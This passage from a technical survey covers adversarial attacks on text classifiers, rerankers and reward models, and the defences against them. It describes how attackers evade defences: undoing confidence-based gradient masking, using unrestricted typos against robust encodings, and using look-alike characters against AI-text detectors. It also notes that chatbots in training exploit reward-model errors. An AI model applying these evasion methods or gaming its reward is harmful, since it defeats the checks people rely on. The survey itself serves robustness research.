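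The effects vary widely. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) tested three models on short Python problems with character-level changes to the code. One type of change lowered one model's pass rate by 22.6% and raised the other two models' rates by 3.0% and 4.2%.

Altered descriptions can do similar harm. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) cites drops of up to 21.2% from variations in wording that developers actually use. It also examines cases in which an altered prompt fixed a faulty program. In 14 of these (27%), a renamed variable led the model to write the program afresh instead of repeating a flawed solution.

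In *Code Roulette* (2025), heavy keyboard typos in the request reduced the similarity between the new program and the original to about 0.3, where identical programs score 1. This does not show that the new programs were wrong, because two quite different programs can both be correct and the study did not measure whether the new ones worked.

Misleading names in code raise the same difficulty as changed meanings in translation. *When Names Disappear* (2025) uses the name "compute_max" for a function that adds numbers and asks models to predict what the program will do. The correct answer stays the same because the name doesn't affect how the program runs. But if the task were to finish a half-written function with that name, a programmer might reasonably write one that finds the maximum.

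Models can also copy misleading names into the code they write. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reconstructed readable code from a deliberately obscured program and kept names that were plausible but wrong. The paper also cites earlier tests on smaller code models, in which misleading names did more harm than random strings.

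## Does training on altered text make a model robust?

The most direct defence is to put altered texts, with their correct labels, into the training data. Adversarial training goes further and runs an attack throughout training, so that the model always learns from the changes that currently harm it most. With θ for the model's parameters and L for its loss, the aim is

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{x′ ∈ B(x)} L(f_θ(x′), y) ].

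The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the version of x in the perturbation set B(x) with the highest loss. The outer minimum is ordinary training on that version. Every altered version x′ keeps the original label y, so if B(x) allows "dreadful" to replace "beautiful", the model learns to label a dreadful film good.

The inner step takes a few gradient steps for images, but for text it is a search through combinations of edits. The attacker must repeat this search on every pass through the data because the model has changed since the last one. At TextFooler's rate of about 1,134 queries per IMDB review, attacking 10,000 reviews once would take about 11 million queries, while one pass of ordinary training would run the model forward and backward 10,000 times. Character attacks are slow too. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, timed Charmer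 at 118 seconds for a batch of 128 texts. At that rate, attacking their 80,000 training captions once would take more than 20 hours.

### Adding attacked texts to the data

The method that needs the least computation is to attack a finished model once, add the resulting texts to the training set and train again. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) notes that early word-level defences could use only a limited number of these examples because attacks are slow. The examples also exploit the old model's weaknesses, and the retrained model may have different ones.

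Training on one attack's output may not help against another. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, trained DeBERTa to classify tweets by emotion and added texts misspelled by DeepWordBug to the training data. Accuracy rose from 8.3% to 29.5% under DeepWordBug, but fell from 5.8% to 4.7% under TextFooler and from 11.8% to 9.3% under PWWS.

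Developers can use a faster attack to search for adversarial examples during training. Yoo and Qi (2021) designed one for this purpose in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*. Their method, A2T, made models more robust to several published attacks, and some of the models also did better on clean text or on text from other domains. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) reports that accelerated adversarial training still takes much longer than standard training.

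### Perturbing the embeddings

Developers can avoid the search through words by shifting the embeddings directly. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard method for images, and it carries over with few changes. Write X for the embeddings of a text, δ for the shift and ε for the greatest length δ may have. The training program starts from a small random δ and repeats three steps K times:

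1. Run the model forward and backward on X + δ to get g, the gradient of the loss with respect to δ.
2. Move δ a distance α in that direction: δ ← δ + α g/‖g‖.
3. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε.

Suppose δ = (0.6, 0), g = (3, 4), α = 0.5 and ε = 0.9. The gradient g has length 5, so a step of length α moves δ by (0.3, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.4). That vector has length 0.98, which is more than ε, so we shrink it to length 0.9 and get (0.82, 0.37).

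Each round requires a full forward and backward pass through the network, but plain PGD uses only the final δ to update the model. A backward pass can also produce the gradient for the model's parameters with almost no extra computation, so *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) collects that gradient in every round and updates the parameters once, using the average. The model therefore learns from K shifted versions of each text instead of one.

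Zhu and colleagues used adversarial training to improve accuracy on clean text. BERT's score on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, rose from 78.3 to 79.4, and the larger RoBERTa's rose from 88.5 to 88.8. This was notable because adversarial training had reduced image classifiers' clean accuracy by as much as 10% to 15%.

They also argued that an attacker who can shift embeddings freely is strictly stronger than one who must use real words. This is true only if the permitted shifts reach the embeddings of the replacement words. If ε is small, the shifts may not reach them, and the model then never trains on the changes a real attacker would make.

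### Searching the region between synonyms

Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, fit the search region to the synonyms themselves. Their method, Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), searches the convex hull of the embeddings of a word and its synonyms, which is the smallest region without dents or gaps that contains them all. For three words it is a triangle. Every point in the hull is a weighted average,

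v̂ᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ v(sⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = exp(ŵᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(ŵᵢₖ),

where v(sⱼ) is the embedding of the j-th permitted word at position i. The softmax keeps the weights positive and makes them add up to 1, so the program can change the numbers ŵ by gradient without ever leaving the hull.

Most points in the hull are blends of words that no attacker could type, so ASCC pushes the search towards real words by penalising the entropy of the weights, −Σⱼ wᵢⱼ log wᵢⱼ. This entropy is 0.69 for an even blend of two words and 0.13 for weights of 0.97 and 0.03. In one test, accuracy under PWWS was 75.7% with the penalty and 61.6% without it.

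The shape of the region made a large difference to a recurrent network on IMDB reviews:

| Region searched in training | Accuracy under the genetic attack | Accuracy under PWWS |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Ball around the embeddings | 20.1% | 11.7% |
| Box containing all synonyms | 64.7% | 59.6% |
| Convex hull (ASCC) | 79.0% | 77.1% |

The box result comes from Jia and colleagues' method, which also aims for a mathematical guarantee, so shape is not the only difference in the comparison.

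ASCC also changes the word embeddings, and each update adjusts those of all synonyms with non-zero weights together. When Dong and colleagues used these embeddings in an otherwise normally trained recurrent network, its accuracy under attack rose from 7.9% to 73.4%.

Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE) starts from random points in the hull (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020, *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*). It draws each point's weights from a Dirichlet distribution, whose settings determine whether a typical point lies near one word or near the average of all the words. It then uses gradients to move the points so that the loss rises, and trains the model on every point along the way.

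At test time, DNE samples again and averages the model's predictions over the samples. But the text may already contain the attacker's word. If someone has replaced "superb" with "splendid", DNE samples among the synonyms of "splendid", some of which are not on the list for "superb". Zhou and colleagues therefore widen the training region to include synonyms of synonyms, at a lower weight. They assume that every point in a word's hull preserves the meaning of the sentence. Chiang and Lee's findings on synonym lists make that doubtful, and synonyms of synonyms are likely to preserve meaning even less reliably.

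Both methods also assume that the attacker picks replacement words from the defender's list. TextFooler considers up to 50 neighbours per word, while DNE's lists hold eight. This may be one reason TextFooler and TextGrad still succeeded on most texts when Hou and colleagues used them to attack an ASCC-trained BERT.

### Typos or word swaps?

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested whether training against one kind of change protects against the other. They trained BERT on the film reviews of SST-2, using either Charmer with a single edit or TextGrad for the inner search. Hou and colleagues had already reported that training with TextGrad makes models more robust. Both versions used TRADES, an objective from image research that penalises differences between the model's outputs on the clean and altered text. The results are averages over five training runs of one pass each:

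| Training | Clean accuracy | Success of one-character attacks | Success of word attacks (TextFooler) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4% | 64.0% | 95.2% |
| Against Charmer | 87.2% | 20.3% | 95.2% |
| Against TextGrad | 80.9% | 67.3% | 71.4% |

Neither kind of training helped against the other kind of attack. A likely explanation is that typos break words into fragments while synonyms are usually intact tokens, so learning to read fragments teaches the model little about synonyms. The researchers conclude that TextGrad training makes typos more harmful, but the rise from 64.0% to 67.3% is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs (4.9 points).

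Multiplying each model's clean accuracy by the attack's failure rate gives the share of all reviews that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Under one-character attacks, this share was about 33% with ordinary training and 69% with Charmer training. Under word attacks, it was about 4% with ordinary training and 23% with TextGrad training. TextGrad training raised accuracy by 19 points under word attacks but lowered it by 11 points on clean text.

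Charmer training lowered clean accuracy by five points, which is more than the "minimal" effect the paper describes. The larger drop with TextGrad may come from mislabelled training texts. By Hou and colleagues' own count, 56.5% of TextGrad's attacks changed the meaning of the sentence, and some of these changes must have made the original label wrong. Clean accuracy rose for about the first 400 steps of TextGrad training and then declined.

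### How extreme confidence imitates robustness

Some reported gains from adversarial training are not real. Raina and colleagues traced them to models whose confidence barely changes from one input to the next, so a score-based attack can't use changes in confidence to choose its edits.

A model's confidence depends on the scale of its logits. Dividing all of them by a number T, called the temperature, before the softmax gives

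P(c) = exp(l_c/T) / Σᵢ exp(lᵢ/T).

With two labels, the confidence in the higher one is 1/(1 + e^(−gap/T)), where the gap is the difference between the two logits. Suppose a review has a gap of 3.0, and an attacker tries two synonyms for one of its words:

| Text | Gap | Confidence at T = 1 | At T = 0.01 | At T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 95.3% | 100% | 50.0075% |
| First synonym | 2.8 | 94.3% | 100% | 50.0070% |
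| Second synonym | 2.0 | 88.1% | 100% | 50.0050% |

At T = 1, the attacker can see that the second synonym does more damage and builds on it. At T = 0.01, the gaps become 300, 280 and 200. The wrong label's probability is then at most about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer normally rounds away when it calculates the confidence, so the two synonyms look equally useless. At T = 10,000, the differences are tiny. The highest logit stays the highest at every temperature, so the model gives the same answers and the same texts fool it.

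Raina and colleagues demonstrated this with DeBERTa on short film reviews. Scaling up an ordinary model's logits, with no further training, raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 54.4%. The scaling had made TextFooler's ranking of words by importance nearly arbitrary. Its rank correlation with the ranking on the unscaled model was only 0.29.

The same thing can happen by accident. DDi-AT, a method adapted from image research, combines the gradients of several PGD perturbations. A DeBERTa model trained with it kept 56.5% accuracy under TextFooler, apparently making it three times as robust as the undefended model. The researchers found that the model's extreme confidence came from DDi-AT rescaling the gradient to the same length at every update. Training programs usually leave the gradient alone or shorten it only when it is very long. Gradients normally shrink as a model becomes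 surer of its training texts, which limits how confident it gets, and rescaling probably removes that limit. Adding the rescaling to ordinary training, without any adversarial examples, had a similar effect.

An attacker who can see the logits can undo this in three steps:

1. Take some clean texts with known labels and find the temperature Tₐ that minimises −Σ log P(correct label; Tₐ) over them. This brings the confidence back to a sensible range.
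2. Run the usual attack on a copy of the model whose logits are divided by Tₐ.
3. Submit the altered texts to the original model.

Most of the apparent robustness then disappeared:

| Model | Average confidence on altered texts | Accuracy under TextFooler | After rescaling the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.0% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary model, logits scaled up | 99.95% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
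| Ordinary training, rescaled gradients | 99.93% | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| PGD, rescaled gradients | 99.90% | 58.0% | 17.7% |
| ASCC, rescaled gradients | 99.92% | 54.3% | 15.1% |
| DDi-AT | 99.91% | 56.5% | 18.4% |

This is gradient masking, although TextFooler uses no gradients. For models with extremely low confidence, fitting the temperature to clean texts did not work well. The attacker then has to try different temperatures and keep the one that makes the attack most damaging, which takes many more queries.

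An attacker who receives only rounded probabilities may be unable to recover the logits. As an alternative, Raina and colleagues found adversarial examples on the ordinary model and tested them on the DDi-AT model. Transfer was a poor substitute, since the DDi-AT model still classified 52.5% of TextFooler's texts correctly. A hard-label attack might do better because it doesn't use confidence scores, but they did not try one.

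### The gains that survive

Without rescaled gradients, the usual methods did make the film-review model somewhat more robust, and adjusting the temperature of the attack barely changed these results. The last two rows of the table show a further method, training at a high temperature, with the attacker rescaling the logits:

| Training | Clean | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
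| Ordinary | 89.0% | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| DeepWordBug's texts added | 87.1% | 34.7% | 22.4% | 26.1% | 37.4% |
| PGD | 88.2% | 33.7% | 19.9% | 26.7% | 26.1% |
| FreeLB | 88.7% | 32.5% | 19.5% | 24.6% | 24.5% |
| ASCC | 87.8% | 33.6% | 15.1% | 23.5% | 26.8% |
| Ordinary, rescaled gradients | 88.6% | 32.4% | 18.8% | 21.4% | 21.1% |
| The same at temperature 200 | 87.6% | 35.8% | 26.8% | 31.5% | 35.2% |

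Most gains were a few points, and ASCC did worse than no defence under TextFooler. The largest gain came from training on the same attack used in the test. A more thorough inner search may also help. When DDi-AT used five PGD steps instead of three, its accuracy under PWWS after rescaling rose from 23.1% to 31.1%, though results varied considerably between runs.

Training at a high temperature means dividing the logits by a large T during training but not afterwards. At T = 200, a gap of 3 between two logits gives a confidence of only 50.4%, and the model needs a gap of about 589 to reach 95%. Training therefore pushes the logits far apart. Raina and colleagues suggest that an attacker must then change the logits more to flip the label. This can only be part of the explanation, because multiplying every logit by the same number widens the gaps without making any text harder to attack. The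 gaps must also have grown relative to how much an edit changes the logits, and the researchers leave the reason to future work.

The effect of high-temperature training also depends on the dataset. On the tweets, accuracy under TextFooler rose only from 5.8% to 6.4%. On AG News, a standard news dataset, training at temperature 20 lowered it from 29.5% to 23.5%. With only about a tenth of the AG News training data, the same temperature raised it from 32.3% to 38.3%.

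### Image search, rerankers and reward models

Recent work has extended adversarial training to models that compare or score texts. *Robustness in Both Domains* applies it to CLIP, a model that matches captions to images by giving both an embedding. The method, LEAF, trains CLIP's text encoder to give a misspelled caption S′ nearly the same embedding as the original encoder gave the clean caption S:

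min_θ Σ max_{S′} ‖f_CLIP(S) − f_θ(S′)‖².

LEAF speeds up the inner search by testing a fixed number of edits, whatever the length of the text. It works like Charmer's search, but tries only 50 random positions and then 50 random characters at the best position. This took 3.2 seconds per batch, compared with 118 for Charmer. After one pass of training, the encoder was almost as robust as one trained with Charmer. Its accuracy under a one-character attack was 59.8%, compared with 60.2% for the Charmer-trained encoder.

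Longer training of a larger encoder raised its accuracy on AG News under such attacks from 44.5% to 63.3%, while clean accuracy fell by less than a point. Training on random typos alone, which requires no search, added 9.9 points, about half of this gain. Although the encoder had trained on single edits, it was also more robust than the original to attacks of up to five edits. When training allowed edits that turned one English word into another, CLIP's accuracy at recognising images fell from 74.7% to 65.5% in one test. Forbidding such edits prevented most of the loss. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not test word swaps.

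Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, looked for transfer across several attacks and kinds of model. Rerankers sort search results by relevance, and reward models score a chatbot's answers while it is being trained. An attack succeeds if an edited irrelevant passage comes first in the ranking, or if an edited bad answer outscores the good one. In training, a penalty applies whenever an edit raises a text's score. The table gives attack success rates. "Simple edits" are random changes to characters and words, and the last attack in each group uses words that a masked language model suggests:

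| Training | Reranker: simple edits | HotFlip | Suggested words | Reward model: simple edits | HotFlip | Suggested words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 97.9% | 93.8% | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| Simple edits | 75.6% | 95.2% | 90.7% | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% |
| HotFlip | 85.2% | 88.3% | 91.4% | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% |
| PGD | 91.1% | 97.6% | 94.9% | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% |
| Combined | 80.8% | 94.5% | 92.4% | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% |

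Training on either simple edits or HotFlip gave some protection against the other, most clearly in the reward model. Attacks with suggested words still succeeded more than 90% of the time, whatever the training. The combined method, which also trains on inserted sentences, slowed these attacks, raising the average number of steps against the reward model from 49 to 83.

These success rates are high partly because the attacker had up to 512 steps and could test up to 256 candidates in each. Tamber and colleagues chose these limits because lower ones made the models look more robust than they were. But the attack doesn't restrict how much the meaning can change, so after dozens of word replacements, a bad answer may say something different or even be unreadable.

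A reward model also receives adversarial inputs in normal use, because a chatbot in training learns to produce whatever scores well, including answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Tamber and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B with an ordinary reward model and another with a reward model that had undergone the combined training at medium strength. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred answers from the copy trained with the combined-training reward model in 46.3% of comparisons and answers from the other copy in 42.6%, with the rest tied. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the original chatbot, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%.

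## Can altered text be corrected or detected before the model reads it?

A developer can leave the classifier unchanged and put another program in front of it that repairs or flags altered text. The same program can protect many classifiers, but an attacker who knows about it can look for changes that get past it.

### A spelling corrector trained on typos

Pruthi and colleagues built a word recogniser, a recurrent network that takes a sentence with misspellings and predicts the intended word at each position. It represents a word by its first letter, its last letter and a count of each letter in between. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same representation, so swapping inner letters has no effect. For other typos, the network relies on the remaining letters and the surrounding words. The researchers trained it on film reviews with a random typo in each word.

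The recogniser knows only 10,000 words, so it often has no answer for a rare one. The researchers tried three ways to handle these words: leave the word unchanged, replace it with the neutral word "a", or pass it to a second recogniser with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words. They also tested After the Deadline, an open-source spelling corrector. The attacker searched for typos that fooled BERT and the corrector together:

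| Corrector in front of BERT | Words wrong after correction | Sensitivity | Clean accuracy | After one edit | After two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| After the Deadline | 11.2% | not measured | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, rare words unchanged | 10.2% | 30.3% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, second recogniser for rare words | 6.9% | 14.7% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
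| Recogniser, "a" for rare words | 10.6% | 11.3% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

All of these did much better than adversarial training, which left BERT at 47.0% after one edit. But the most accurate corrector was not the best defence. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to the corrector's sensitivity. They define sensitivity as the average of u/n, where n is the number of altered versions the attacker can make by misspelling a word and u is the number of different inputs that reach the classifier after correction. If a word has 200 misspellings, a sensitivity of 30.3% leaves the attacker about 61 different inputs to try, and 11.3% leaves about 23. Writing "a" for every unrecognised word loses some information but leaves the attacker fewer options. Its advantage over the second recogniser is only two points for BERT after one edit, but it also appeared in all three recurrent networks.

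Replacing words with a neutral word can reduce accuracy when rare words matter. When BERT judged whether two sentences meant the same thing, this replacement lowered its accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 84% because it overwrote correctly spelled names.

### One code for a word and its typos

In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) tested the corrector against an attacker who can make one typo in every word. Such an attacker can choose from 431,842,320 versions of even a short sentence like "the movie was miserable". Across six language tasks, BERT with the corrector averaged 78.2% accuracy on clean text and 35.3% when the attacker ran a limited search for harmful typos.

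One defence replaces each word with a code instead of trying to recover the original word. It sorts the 100,000 most common words into clusters and uses the most common word in each cluster as that cluster's code. A misspelling gets the code of the most common word it could have come from. BERT then trains on the codes and never receives the raw text.

The difficulty is that different words can share a typo. "Aut" could come from "at" or "aunt", so unless those two words share a code, an attacker can move one of them into the other's cluster. Putting every such pair together makes the codes stable, but the classifier can no longer tell the words apart. Jones and colleagues therefore balance two scores. If ρ(w) is the frequency of word w and |B(w)| is the number of codes an attacker can reach by misspelling it,

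Stability = −Σ ρ(w) |B(w)|.

For the other score, each word gets a vector v(w) with a 1 in its own place and 0 elsewhere, and μ(w) is the average of the vectors in its cluster, weighted by frequency:

Fidelity = −Σ ρ(w) ‖v(w) − μ(w)‖².

The program starts with every word in its own cluster. It repeatedly merges the pair of clusters that most raises 0.7 × stability + 0.3 × fidelity, until no merger raises it further. In a language of two words, merging them lowers fidelity by 0.18 if their frequencies are 0.9 and 0.1, and by 0.5 if they are equally common. The method therefore tends to merge rare words into common ones.

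Most sentences can produce only a few sequences of codes, whatever typos the attacker makes, and 66% of the film reviews in SST-2 can produce only one. Jones and colleagues could therefore run the classifier on every possible sequence and calculate the true worst-case accuracy without relying on an attack. It averaged 71.3% over the six tasks. Clean accuracy fell from 86.2% to 76.1%. The drop was larger, from 84.6% to 69.1%, for judging whether one sentence follows from another, where exact wording matters more.

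### Charmer breaks both defences

Both defences assume that the attacker obeys certain rules. Abad Rocamora and colleagues listed five of them and attacked each defence with Charmer, their greedy search over character edits, first with all the rules, then with none, and then dropping one rule at a time. These are the success rates on SST-2:

| Rules the attacker follows | BERT with the corrector | BERT with robust encodings |
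|---|---|---|
| All five | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| None | 100% | 100% |
| All except "use only lowercase English letters" | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| All except "keep the first letter" | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| All except "keep the last letter" | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| All except "leave words under four letters alone" | 74.6% | 1.0% |
| All except "edit each word only once" | 74.1% | 5.5% |

The corrector failed on most reviews even with all the rules in force, because Charmer could make up to ten edits, whereas Pruthi and colleagues had allowed one or two. With no rules, Charmer needed 1.28 edits on average to get past the corrector, slightly fewer than the 1.47 it needed against BERT alone.

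Robust encodings held up almost perfectly under the rules, as expected from the worst-case calculation. But that calculation covers only typos in the assumed perturbation set. Without the lowercase rule, an attacker can put a space inside "beautiful", and the encoder then treats the two pieces as separate words. Neither piece is one inner-letter edit away from "beautiful", so the word's code is lost. TextBugger had already used this kind of edit in 2018, changing "foolish" to "f oolish".

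Freer edits can change a text's meaning, as when "not" becomes "now", but this cannot account for the 98.1% because that test still prohibited edits to short words. Abad Rocamora and colleagues do accept edits that make a single word unreadable if the sentence as a whole keeps its meaning.

The rules about inner letters came from research on what people can read, and attackers have no reason to follow them. A developer could build the clusters for a wider set of typos, but then more words would share typos. If first letters can change, "good", "food" and "wood" all do, and a classifier that cannot distinguish "good" from "food" will perform poorly on restaurant reviews.

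### Cleaning up Unicode

Look-alike and invisible characters need a different kind of repair. Unicode normalisation is a standard procedure that replaces equivalent ways of writing a character with a single one. Its broadest form, NFKC, turns bold, circled and full-width letters into ordinary ones, which would undo much of the damage from stylised text.

NFKC normalization misses several other character-level changes. It leaves Cyrillic "а" and Latin "a" as they are because Unicode defines them as different letters. It also keeps zero-width spaces, backspaces and the codes that reorder text on screen. Developers need separate filters for these characters, and a table of look-alike letters.

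A filter designed for a particular attack can sometimes restore the original text exactly. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) describes an attack on detectors of AI-written text that puts a zero-width space before and after every visible character. Deleting every zero-width space undoes it. Training a model to resist altered text is a poor substitute for filtering. In *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), a competition to detect AI-written text, look-alike letters were the hardest attack to resist, even though the competitors had the code that produced them. The organisers concluded that it is difficult to make a model robust to this attack without cleaning the text first. The competitors knew the attack, but the attack did not adapt to their defences. An attacker who knew the filter could choose a look-alike letter that it doesn't cover, or use ordinary typos, which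 contain only permitted characters.

Cleaning can also damage legitimate text. NFKC turns "10²" into "102". Converting Cyrillic letters to Latin ones would garble Russian. A program could convert only words that mix the two alphabets, but it would miss an English word such as "cope", which an attacker can write entirely in Cyrillic letters. Persian uses an invisible character, the zero-width non-joiner, to keep parts of a word from joining, and some Arabic and Hebrew documents need the reordering codes. A filter that suits an English-only service may therefore be wrong for a multilingual one.

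### One code for a group of synonyms

A swapped word is spelled correctly, so none of these repairs affects it. Wang and colleagues applied the idea of shared codes to synonyms. They define a word's neighbours as the ten closest words within a set distance, using word vectors adjusted to keep opposites apart. Their program goes through the dictionary from the most common word to the rarest. Each word without a code takes the code of its nearest neighbour that has one, or becomes its own code if no neighbour does. Any of its neighbours still without a code then get the same one.

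With the defense, BERT's accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews fell from 92.3% to 89.5%, but its accuracy under the PWWS attack rose from 40.7% to 89.3%. On Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions sorted by topic, accuracy under PWWS rose from 34.3% to 66.8%. The attacks ran against the defended models, on 200 texts each.

However, the researchers built the attacker's synonym lists from the same word vectors as the defender's codes. Most permitted swaps therefore replaced a word with one with the same code, which explains why PWWS lowered accuracy on IMDB by only 0.2 points. The typo rules have the same weakness. An attacker who takes replacements from BERT, or from a longer list of neighbours, can choose words with different codes, and these tests do not cover such attacks.

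Merging words also removes distinctions between them. To test whether this matters, Wang and colleagues replaced 10% of the words in news items with arbitrary ones, and an ordinary classifier's accuracy fell by only 2.4%. But the topic of a news item is usually clear from many words, so this result is weak evidence that merging is harmless in tasks where a single word can decide the answer.

### Detecting swaps by how rare the words are

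Synonym attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) measured this for the PWWS attack on IMDB in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*. The words PWWS replaced typically appeared about 990 times in the training data, and their replacements about 80 times.

Their detector, FGWS, reverses the process:

1. Find every word in the text whose frequency is below a threshold.
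2. Replace each one with its most common synonym or near neighbour, if that is more common than the word itself.
3. Run the classifier on the new text and see how far its confidence in the original label has fallen.
4. If the fall exceeds a second threshold, flag the text as adversarial.

In one example, the PWWS attack changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", and the classifier's label went from positive to negative, with 56.3% confidence. The FGWS detector changed the two substituted words back to "smart" and "sweet", and the classifier then labeled the review positive with 99.9% confidence. FGWS flagged the text because the classifier's confidence in "negative" had dropped so sharply.

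On IMDB, FGWS caught 76.4% of PWWS's successful attacks on a RoBERTa classifier and wrongly flagged 9.3% of clean reviews. That false-alarm rate matters because most text is clean. If 100 of 10,000 reviews were adversarial, FGWS would catch about 76 of them and flag about 921 clean ones, so 92% of its alarms would be false. A developer can avoid rejecting honest users by ignoring the alarms and classifying the rewritten text. Rewriting clean text lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by only 0.2 points on IMDB and 1.8 on SST-2.

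An attacker could try to evade FGWS by using only common words. Mozes and colleagues ran a preliminary test in which the attacker could replace words only with equally common ones. The attacks became much weaker because the attacker had fewer words to choose from, so the test did not establish whether FGWS would detect them.

### Random substitutions and a vote

Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, answered that question by directly attacking both FGWS and their own detector, RS&V. RS&V is based on the idea that an adversarial example depends on a particular combination of words, which random changes will break up. As a first check, they randomly hid 40% of the words in news items. The classifier still labelled over 90% of the clean items correctly, and it now labelled half of the adversarial ones correctly too.

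RS&V uses synonyms instead of blanks. It makes 25 copies of a news item and replaces 60% of the words in each copy with random synonyms, leaving the most common words alone. It adds up the model's logits for each label across the copies. If the label with the highest total differs from the model's label for the text as received, RS&V flags the text and returns the label with the highest total. This vote is usually right, even though many of the copies are nonsense (for example, one contains the phrase "blue users at risk").

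The next table shows a convolutional network's accuracy on news items. An unaware attacker searched against the undefended network, and an aware attacker searched against the network and detector together. HLA is a hard-label attack.

| Attack | No defence | FGWS, attacker unaware | FGWS, attacker aware | RS&V, attacker unaware | RS&V, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 43.6% | 76.2% | 48.3% | 84.1% | 83.3% |
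| PWWS | 37.1% | 75.8% | 45.4% | 85.1% | 81.4% |
| Particle swarm | 36.4% | 76.2% | 42.7% | 86.8% | 84.8% |
| HLA | 41.9% | 80.0% | 50.9% | 88.1% | 89.4% |

FGWS lost most of its benefit once the attacker could query it. Existing attacks were enough when run against the whole system, presumably because their searches ended up selecting common words.

RS&V lost almost nothing, but its randomness may be hiding adversarial examples from the attacker rather than removing them. It draws new synonyms for every query, so the same text gets a different score each time, and an attacker who tries each replacement once cannot tell a real improvement from luck. Wang and colleagues suggest that this uncertainty makes the search harder. That would be a form of gradient masking, and a known way around it is to average over many random draws, as Athalye and colleagues did in 2018 to break randomised image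 defences. Averaging 100 queries would cut the noise in RS&V's scores to a tenth. Wang and colleagues report no such attack, so their figures show that RS&V resists standard searches, but not that few adversarial examples remain. They also left out DISP, an older detector that uses one BERT model to find altered words and another to restore them, because attacking it would have taken too much computation.

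### Moving the embedding back among natural texts

A defence can also act inside the model, just before the final decision. The embeddings of natural texts fill only a small region, called a manifold, of the space of possible vectors. Nguyen and Luu (2022), in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, found that the embeddings of adversarial texts tend to fall outside this manifold, while those of texts with the same share of words swapped at random stay close to it.

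They trained a generator G, a network that turns random numbers into artificial embeddings resembling those of natural texts. Besides a random vector z, it takes a number c that selects one of several separate clusters of embeddings. For a new text, the defence works as follows:

1. Compute the text's embedding t.
2. Use a helper network to choose the cluster c that t most likely belongs to.
3. Draw several random vectors z and keep the one for which ‖G(z, c) − t‖ is smallest.
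4. Classify G(z, c) in place of t.

On IMDB, this raised RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 1.0% to 66.8% and under BERT-Attack from 0.1% to 51.6%, with no loss on clean text. The separate clusters were essential, since a similar generator without them left accuracy under BERT-Attack at 2.9%. Gains were smaller for some other models, and XLNet reached only 21.3% under BERT-Attack.

Nguyen and Luu used the standard versions of these attacks, which are not designed to keep the embedding near natural ones. An adaptive attacker could favor replacements that move the embedding from one natural region to another. The random draws in step 3 may also disrupt a score-based search, as in RS&V. Until someone tries adaptive attacks, the figures are best read as upper limits on the defended models' robustness.

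### Rewriting the text with a language model

Large language models can do the work of a corrector and a synonym filter together. In principle, a rewriter looks for the clean text x that best explains the received text z. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) expresses this with Bayes' rule:

p(x | z) ∝ p(x) p(z | x).

The first factor is how plausible x is as ordinary text, and the second is how likely x is to turn into z. For "you've sern them a million times", both "seen" and "stern" are one typo away, but "seen" fits the sentence far better. The formula also shows that rewriting is weak against fluent synonym swaps. The altered sentence is already plausible, so the best guess may be to leave it alone. The paper mainly considers gibberish strings that attackers attach to harmful requests, and these strings are much easier to recognise as unnatural. It offers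 the formula only as an intuition, since a real language model need not follow it exactly.

*Reformulation is All You Need* (2025) had GPT-4o paraphrase altered texts, summarise them, or translate them into another language and back. Classifiers' accuracy recovered to over 75% on texts from attacks including PWWS, TextFooler and TextBugger, and a small GPT-2 model trained to imitate the rewriting did about as well. The attacks had finished before the rewriting began, so this result does not measure how often an adaptive attacker would succeed by sending each candidate through the rewriter and keeping the changes that survive.

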